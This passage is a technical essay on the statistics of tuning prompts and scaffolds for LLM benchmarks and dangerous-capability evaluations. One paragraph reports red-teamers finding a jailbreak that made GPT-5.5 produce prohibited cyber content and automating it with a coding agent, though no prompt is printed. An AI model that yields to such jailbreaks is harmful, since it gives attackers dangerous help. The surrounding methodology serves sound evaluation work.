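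The search could produce infinitely many prompts if the feedback or the number of rounds is unlimited. Someone who reads the missed items and the model's answers may respond with any prompt, and a search that continues until the score is good enough has no limit on its rounds. Capping the prompt's length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but still too large for a useful interval. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10⁵⁰⁰ texts, and the interval would extend 107 points either side of the score. This width reflects a real risk, because an optimiser that can read the items could write some of their answers into the prompt.

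### Releasing a score only when it improves

Machine learning competitions have the same problem, since entrants submit predictions, see their scores on hidden labels and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that an entrant who knows nothing about the task can still score well. The entrant submits sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Each kept set is slightly more accurate than chance on these particular items, and voting combines these small advantages.

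With 500 yes-or-no items and 200 random submissions, the majority vote would score about 64%, although its population score is 50%. The best of the 200 submissions would score only about 56%. A Bonferroni interval that counted all 201 submissions would extend about 8 points on either side of the majority vote's score, so it would nearly always miss the true 50%. With k submissions and n items, the error from this attack grows like √(k/n), while the error for k submissions fixed in advance grows only like √((log k)/n).

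Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. The Ladder rounds each new score it releases to a multiple of the margin.

This keeps the number of possible histories small. If the margin is η and scores lie between 0 and 1, there can be only about 1/η improvements, and the timing and new score of each are enough to reconstruct the whole exchange. Blum and Hardt count these histories, apply Hoeffding's inequality to every submission that could occur in them, and show that the Ladder's largest error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrant uses.

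The guarantee covers only the best population score among the submissions so far. Other researchers have proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions when each may depend on the earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't estimate every submission's score.

The guarantee is too weak for most benchmarks. With 50 prompts and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a 95% error bound of about 40 points on a 500-item benchmark and about 7 points on one with 100,000 items. Like the branching count, this is a worst-case bound, and typical errors should be much smaller.

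A second version of the Ladder replaces the preset margin with one standard error of the difference between the two sets of predictions, or 1.3 points in the running example. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic because it ignores the repeated testing and the dependence on earlier scores. They tried it against the majority-vote attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased as the number of submissions grew, while the Ladder's bias was no larger than luck among the random guesses would explain.

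Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition. The rankings were almost the same as on the ordinary leaderboard. There had been little overfitting to begin with, so this mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest competition. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild because people who use the scores only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the last one are already behaving much like the Ladder.

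Opening more accounts weakens the protection, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, up to logarithmic factors. Colleagues who tune prompts on the same items and share their results are like one entrant with several accounts.

### Hiding the holdout behind noise

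The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues lets a developer check every prompt, not just the best so far. It builds on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which used random noise to answer long series of questions in which each question can depend on earlier answers. The developer tunes freely on one set of items, and an algorithm called Thresholdout controls access to a second set, the holdout. For each prompt, Thresholdout works as follows.

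1. It computes the prompt's score on both sets of items.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point plus some random noise, it returns the score on the tuning items. The developer learns only that the prompt hasn't overfitted noticeably.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

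Because of the noise, replacing any one holdout item would hardly change the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. This property still holds after further processing, so a prompt written in response to the answers can't depend much on any single holdout item either. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items, n, as long as the number of overfitted prompts is at most on the order of n².

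This guarantee again requires a very large benchmark. Suppose a developer wants to check 50 prompts, with each holdout score within 5 points of the population score with 95% probability. Even with a budget of one overfitted prompt, Dwork and colleagues' noise level and simpler sample-size formula call for about 640,000 holdout items. Fewer may be enough in practice, since that number is sufficient but not necessary, but the formula offers no guarantee for a benchmark of 500 items.

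Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout without adding noise. If nearly all the answers are the same, the whole exchange can be described briefly, so few different exchanges are possible. The table row with at most two passes uses this idea.

Both the Ladder and the reusable holdout require someone to keep the scores from the developer, but a developer who runs the benchmark on their own computer can always see them. For a benchmark of a few hundred or a few thousand items, using separate items for the search and the final score is more practical.

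### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues build their method, SIREN, on this separation. The optimiser can use the development items in any way. When it has finished, the developer freezes a shortlist of the best prompts and scores them on evaluation items that the search did not use. However adaptive the search was, the shortlist is fixed before the prompts are scored on those items, so the sup-t method works here too. For ten prompts that score about 25% on 1,251 fresh items, with a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is about 2.5 and the intervals extend 3.1 percentage points either side.

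SIREN instead estimates the score of a rule that chooses randomly among the shortlisted prompts, with higher-scoring prompts more likely to be chosen.

1. Split the evaluation items at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Compute the score S(k) of each prompt k on the scoring half, and give the prompt a softmax weight proportional to exp(S(k)/τ), where τ is the temperature.
3. Compute each prompt's score on the held-out half, and average these scores using the weights.
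4. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN computes the confidence interval with a multiplier bootstrap like the one for a fixed sweep. An item affects the averaged scores when it is in a held-out half and the weights when it is in a scoring half. SIREN calculates both effects to a first approximation and adds them up over all the splits to get each item's total contribution. It then multiplies the centred contributions by random normal draws, one per item, and repeats this 2,000 times to find how much the estimate varies. The largest deviation in each repetition is used to build a simultaneous band over all models and tuning budgets, by the same logic as the sup-t critical value.

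The weights must change smoothly with the scores. If the rule picked only the top prompt, a small change in the scores would usually leave the choice unchanged but occasionally switch it to another prompt. A first-order approximation doesn't capture those jumps. In simulations with two prompts and 500 items, picking the top prompt gave coverage as low as 89.8% when one prompt was slightly better than the other. With softmax weights at a temperature of 0.1, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

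The interval's coverage for the soft rule's average score approaches 95% as the number of evaluation items grows, conditional on the finished search and with the shortlist and the number of splits fixed. The interval doesn't account for how the shortlist would change with different development items, so it is not an interval for the result of rerunning the whole search. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended adaptive search to future work.

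### The experiments on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used two optimisers, random search and DSPy, with budgets of 500,000, 1.5 million, 3 million and 6.5 million tokens. Each search used 100 questions for tuning, and the evaluation pool for mathematics had 1,251. The shortlists contained ten prompts for random search and six for DSPy.

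The table shows how far each reported score was from a common reference value, averaged over the 44 combinations of model and budget. For each split, the repeated-splits method selects the single best prompt on one half of the evaluation items and scores it on the other half. The last column is the first numeric column minus the second.

| Subject and optimiser | Winner's score | Repeated splits | SIREN | Winner minus splits |
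|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 | 0.93 |

The +3.06 is measured against the score of SIREN's own soft rule, which at the experiments' temperature of 1 is close to a plain average of the shortlisted prompts' scores. When those scores differ only slightly, the soft rule's score exceeds the plain average by roughly their variance divided by the temperature. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the excess is about 0.05² = 0.0025, or a quarter of a point.

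The repeated splits give a better estimate of how much of the 3 points is luck. Their scores have no winner's curse, because each prompt is scored on items that weren't used to select it, but they are still 2.25 points above the reference. Those 2.25 points are mostly the real advantage of using the best prompt instead of a nearly random one. Only the remaining 0.81 points can be inflation, and part of that comes from the noisier choice on half of the items. This 0.81-point difference is similar for all four combinations of subject and optimiser. It is also close to the 0.84 points that luck alone would produce if ten equally good prompts scored 25% on 1,251 items with a correlation of 0.8.

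The common reference can be misleading. On mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the model Phi-3.5 scored 19.2% with its default prompt. The winner's score was 23.4% and the repeated splits gave 23.5%, so a developer who deployed the best prompt would have gained about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count the winner's score as pointing in the wrong direction, because the soft rule's reference value was 17.5%, below the default. Only a developer who picked from the shortlist almost at random would have lost accuracy.

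### Each method against its own target

Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with a target for its own rule, across all 176 combinations of subject, optimiser, model and budget. The mean absolute error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Against the common reference, the mean absolute error of the winner's score had been 1.85 points. Both methods were right about whether tuning had beaten the default in 165 of the 176 cases.

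This removes most of SIREN's apparent advantage. The 0.22 points are the average loss from picking a prompt on redrawn questions, so they don't measure the winner's curse either. The analysis treated the observed questions as the whole population, drew new sets of questions from them 10,000 times, picked the best prompt each time, and looked up that prompt's score in the full table. The target is the average of these scores. The reported score is the highest in the same table, so it can never be below the target. The 0.22 points leave out any luck in which questions the benchmark contains. The comparison with repeated splits includes that luck, so about 0.8 points is the better estimate of the inflation, or at least of its upper limit.

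Luck can still decide a comparison between two models when one gets a longer search. Zhang and colleagues simulated two equally good systems on 500 shared items. The first system came out ahead 48% of the time when each reported the best of three equally good candidates, and 94% of the time when the first had 50 candidates and the second still had three. SIREN's intervals for the two systems always overlapped, so neither counted as the winner, although requiring intervals not to overlap is a stricter standard than comparing two scores.

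Zhang and colleagues also tested how close SIREN's conditional estimate is to the result of rerunning the search. They tuned Qwen3-8B on the law questions with five different development samples and two random seeds for each. SIREN's estimate for one of these runs, chosen beforehand, was 34.96%. The prompts returned by the ten searches averaged 35.20% on separate questions. The soft rule in the chosen run differed from the average returned prompt by −0.47 points, but the 95% interval, from −2.98 to 1.89, is too wide to show that the two targets agree to within a point.

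A developer who plans to deploy the single best prompt gains little from SIREN at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature would bring the soft rule closer to that choice, but it would also make the weights change more abruptly, which caused the poor coverage of the hard choice. A simpler method is to let the optimiser finish, then score only its best prompt on fresh items. The ordinary interval is then valid, as it is with a simple split of the items.

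If the developer resumes tuning after seeing the score on the fresh items, those items can't serve this purpose again. If someone else holds the items and reports only whether the prompt passed a fixed threshold, the developer can return after each fail and stop at the first pass. Ten such attempts need the same correction as ten prompts written in advance, a multiplier of 2.81.

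## What can be said about settings nobody tried

Fresh items protect a developer from reporting a score that is too high, but a safety evaluator usually worries about reporting one that is too low. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can score above 75% on a test of hacking skills. In the earlier example with prompts A, B and C, the highest observed score was 74%, but a prompt nobody had written would have reached 78%. A benchmark compiler would object that C's population score is only 71%, while the safety evaluator would be concerned that the model is over the limit and the sweep didn't reveal it. After release, many users will keep searching for better prompts, some with more time and skill than the evaluator had.

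### The best of the settings tried

For the settings in the sweep, the evaluator can set valid limits in both directions. As explained earlier, only the lower limit needs the sup-t correction. With a 2.5% risk of error on each side, a 95% interval for the highest population score among the settings tried runs from

the highest value of M(j) − c·SE(j) to the highest value of M(j) + 1.96·SE(j),

where c is the one-sided sup-t multiplier at the 97.5% level. In the running example of 20 prompts, 500 items and a correlation of 0.8, c is about 2.65. The interval therefore extends 5.4 points below the top score but only 4.0 above it. The zoom interval of Zrnic and Fithian covers the same target, but when the prompts are close in quality it extends as far upwards as downwards.

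The lower limit also holds for the best possible setting, because that setting is at least as good as the best one tried. An evaluator can therefore use a sweep to show that a model has a dangerous ability. The upper limit holds only for the settings tried, and a better calculation can't extend it to the others.

Suppose two models behave identically under all 20 prompts in a sweep. The first never has a population score above 72% under any prompt, while the second solves every item if the prompt contains a certain phrase, which none of the 20 does. The scores from sweeps of the two models have the same distribution, so any method for calculating an upper limit on a model's best score over all prompts gives the same distribution of limits for both. For the limit to hold for the second model in 95% of sweeps, it must be 100% in those sweeps, so it must also be 100% in 95% of sweeps of the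 first model. Adding items or repeating the runs doesn't help, because neither provides any information about the missing phrase.

### Settings drawn at random

An informative upper limit requires an assumption about how the untried settings relate to the tried ones. One option is to assume that the tried settings were drawn independently from a stated search distribution. For example, the evaluator might give a language model a fixed instruction to paraphrase the benchmark's prompt and sample 20 paraphrases independently. Twenty prompts that the evaluator thought up don't satisfy this assumption.

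If a 21st paraphrase comes from the same source as the first 20, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the best, so the new one has a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of beating all the others. Likewise, the best of the next m paraphrases beats the best of the first 20 with probability m/(m + 20). Trying another 20 paraphrases gives an even chance of finding a better one, and trying another 180 gives a 90% chance.

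The evaluator can also put an upper bound on the share of paraphrases that would score higher than the best one drawn. If a share q of all paraphrases were better than some score, 20 random draws would miss all of them with probability (1 − q)²⁰. This probability falls to 5% at q = 13.9%, so with 95% confidence, at most about 14% of paraphrases are better than the best one found. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 draws, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

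These calculations ignore noise in the scores. They hold for scores on the same 500 items, but the paraphrase that scores highest on those items may not have the highest population score. Suppose the paraphrases' population scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise specific to each paraphrase has a standard deviation of 0.92 points, as in the running example. A new paraphrase then has a higher population score than the winner about one time in seven, instead of one time in 21.

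Neither figure measures how much better the untried paraphrases are. The limit of 14% would be the same whether the model scored a tenth of a point more with those paraphrases or solved every item. The figures also apply only to more draws from the same source, so even a very large sample of paraphrases can't be used to estimate how often experts will succeed with other methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a search by experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), who found a single jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited content for all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the jailbreak across the queries.

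### Tuning curves

Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, turn this kind of reasoning into a forecast of how a search will progress. They studied hyperparameters, which are choices about training such as the learning rate, but the mathematics works for any settings drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores at most y. The best of k draws is at most y only if all k of them are, which has probability

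F(y)^k.

The tuning curve plots the median of this best score against k. The median is the score y at which F(y)^k = 0.5, or F(y) = 0.5^(1/k). With five draws, the median best score is at the 87th percentile of single draws, and with 100 it is at the 99.3rd.

F is unknown, so Lourie and colleagues first construct a band that contains all of F with the stated probability. Raising the band's edges to the power k gives limits for the best of k draws, for every k at once. If scores vary continuously, the value of F at the i-th lowest of n scores follows a known distribution, whatever the shape of F. Because the band uses this distribution, it is narrower than a constant-width band near the top scores, which matter most for the best of k.

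After 20 draws, up to 14% of the distribution may lie above the highest score seen. The median for the best of five draws is at the 87th percentile, inside that top 14%, so the data give no upper limit on it below 100%. The upper limit from 20 draws is therefore informative only up to the best of four, even when it covers one value of k at a time. Covering all values of k at once takes more draws. Lourie and colleagues found that they needed about 6.25 × k draws to set an upper limit for the first k steps of a search with 80% confidence.

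| Search to be forecast | Percentile of its median result | Draws needed for an upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 87.1 | 31 |
| Best of 20 | 96.6 | 125 |
| Best of 100 | 99.3 | 625 |
| Best of 1,000 | 99.93 | 6,250 |

An evaluator can therefore set an upper limit only for searches much smaller than the one already carried out. This is enough for the method's purpose, which is to compare two models at the same modest search effort, but it is much less useful when other people will search harder than the evaluator did.

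Resampling the observed scores doesn't avoid this restriction, because a resample can never contain a score higher than the best one seen. In simulations with 50 draws, the coverage of bootstrap bands was close to 95% at the start of the tuning curve but then fell sharply. Lourie and colleagues' bands had exactly the stated coverage. However, benchmark accuracy isn't quite continuous, and for such scores they guarantee coverage only for a constant-width version. With 20 draws and 95% confidence, the upper limit of that version stops being informative at about the best of two draws. Both versions forecast the best observed score on the same items, so for a benchmark the forecast includes any winner's curse.

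A stronger assumption allows a longer forecast. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) assume that performance varies smoothly and is approximately quadratic near its peak. If d hyperparameters matter, the share of random draws that score within a small distance δ of the best possible score is then proportional to δ^(d/2). We can therefore use the spacing of the top scores to estimate the best possible score, with a confidence interval. The same relationship gives the rate at which a search slows down, since halving the gap between the best score so far and the best possible score takes twice as many draws if d = 2 and eight times as many if d = 6.

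Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 configurations in each of three experiments and found that the predicted shape fitted the best third to half of the search space. They could also forecast the rest of a search from its first 48 draws. But there is no reason to expect scores to vary smoothly across prompts, because the theory requires scales on which small changes have small effects, and changing one word of a prompt can have a large effect. Even for hyperparameters, the interval is only for the best score within the chosen search space, and the theory holds only if that space contains the peak.

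### A whole pool of prompts

PromptEval, a method described by Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the scores of all the prompts in a given pool without running each one on every item. It models the probability that prompt i gets item j right as

1/(1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))),

where θ_i measures how good the prompt is and β_j how hard the item is. More elaborate versions predict θ_i from the prompt's wording. The evaluator runs each prompt on a few items, spreading the runs evenly, fits the model and uses it to fill in the missing results. On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates of the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates, for about the cost of running two templates in full.

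Tuning curves describe draws that nobody has made yet, whereas PromptEval covers only a finite pool of prompts that someone has already written. Polo and colleagues leave an evolving set of prompts to future work. They prove that PromptEval's estimates approach the true distribution as the pool and the benchmark grow, but only if their model of right and wrong answers is correct. In its basic form, the model assumes that a better prompt improves the odds of success by the same factor on every item. A prompt that helps with algebra and hurts with geometry would violate this assumption.

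Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile of the distribution as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. By the formula for tuning curves, this score is also the median result of trying 13 or 14 templates at random and keeping the best. That seems a low standard for an expert, and much too low for a determined attacker. Polo and colleagues also found that the median was easy to estimate, but percentiles near the extremes were usually hard to estimate and needed more runs. Safety evaluators need estimates of the top of the distribution.

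### How much better settings have added

A sweep can't bound the effect of untried settings, so evaluators have to rely on what stronger elicitation has achieved in the past. For agents, the largest effects often come from the scaffold, or harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The first, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the same model fills all three roles. The third writes a complete plan before carrying it out.

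Each of five models attempted the 86 harder (Level 2) questions three times with each scaffold. The table leaves out runs that failed because of a fault affecting Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 |
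| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus is an uncertain measure of the scaffold's effect. The fault ended about a fifth of Opus's runs with the two structured scaffolds, and if those runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so part of the gap may come from the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. Their scores differ by only about a point for Opus, but by 26 points for Haiku and 11 points for Gemini.

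The gap between GPT-5.5's highest and lowest scores could be partly luck. With only 86 questions and a correlation of 0.8 between scaffolds, three equally good scaffolds would still show a gap of about 3 points on average. Starace reports that the interval for this gap narrowly excludes zero, but that is weak evidence because the gap can never be negative, so resampling would nearly always give an interval above zero.

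Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. This held on the easier questions, where the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 25, 13 and 3 points, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap. An evaluator therefore can't assume that elicitation will matter less as models improve. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to save money, so even the best scores in the table may be well below what these models can do.

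Scores vary just as widely in other comparisons. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of a set of software tasks, depending on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also cites a difference of nearly 48 points for a single model on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified. That difference is the largest of many comparisons, so the winner's curse probably inflates it too.

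Scores often differ little between scaffolds that people have worked hard on. In the survey, Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% with OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and 80.9% in Anthropic's own report. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compared two specialised coding agents with its own default scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It measured the length of task that a model can complete. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 seemed to do better than METR's scaffolds.

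These results suggest that a weak scaffold can lower a model's score by 10 to 30 points, while replacing one good scaffold with another often changes little. It is somewhat reassuring when two good scaffolds give similar scores, but both may lack the same thing, which is sometimes just a larger token budget. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

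Many papers also don't test the best models available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) rated the models in 12,668 papers on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the testing dates were estimates, and the median gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated the date. No search over prompts would close this gap, because it comes from the choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor also found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, so readers often can't tell which setting produced a score.

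### What the guidance asks for

OpenAI advises outside evaluators to choose the scaffold according to the claim they want to make. To show what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure". If performance is still improving at the largest feasible budget, the report should present the score as a lower bound. To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance.

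*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes a similar distinction. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and other settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. It advises evaluators to explore with two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the items, report results on the remaining 20–30%, and record every setting they tried or discarded.

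With 500 items, the suggested split leaves only 100 to 150 for the final score, so the interval around a score of 70% would extend 7 to 9 points either side. An even split would reduce that to 5.7 points. Using most of the items for tuning makes sense if missing a good setting is a greater danger than a wide interval. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that large benchmarks don't need to use such a large share of their items for tuning.

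For its capability index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and the company hosting the model, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This is sensible when the settings really differ, as low and high reasoning effort do. When they don't, the rule favours models that people have tested more often. Suppose two models both have a population score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, but the first has results from five equally good settings and the second from only one. The first model's highest score will be about 3.5 points higher on average if the errors are independent, and 1.6 points higher if they have a correlation of 0.8.

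### One setting for all, or the strongest for each

Standardised settings are cheap for a benchmark compiler to run, other people can repeat them, and no developer can climb the ranking by searching longer than its rivals. If the compiler fixes the setting in advance, the ordinary confidence interval is valid. Starace also cites work by Ndzomga on 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold changed the scores but left the order of the models fairly stable.

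However, a shared setting can still favour one model. With ReAct, GPT-5.5 led Opus by about 20 points on the harder GAIA questions. With the planner, actor and rater scaffold, Opus led by 6 points or trailed by 8, depending on how one counts failed runs. OpenAI suggests using a fixed set of scaffolds, which reduces this problem. The compiler can run every model with every scaffold and report each model's best score. The sup-t intervals apply because the set is fixed.

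The argument for maximum elicitation is that users choose their own prompts and tools after release, and a dangerous ability matters even if only a few of them can bring it out. Missing such an ability may do far more harm than overestimating a safe model. But maximum elicitation has no natural stopping point, and its results depend on the evaluator's skill and budget as well as on the model. OpenAI warns that testing safeguards with an unrealistically large budget can overstate a risk.

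An evaluator can make the question answerable by specifying who will search and how hard. If attackers are likely to try 20 random paraphrases, testing 125 randomly drawn paraphrases is enough to set an upper limit on their typical result with 80% confidence. If attackers are more likely to use an automatic optimiser, the evaluator can treat each complete run as a single draw. After 20 independent runs with the same budget, a 21st run on the same items has a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all, even if the optimiser adapts its prompts during each run.
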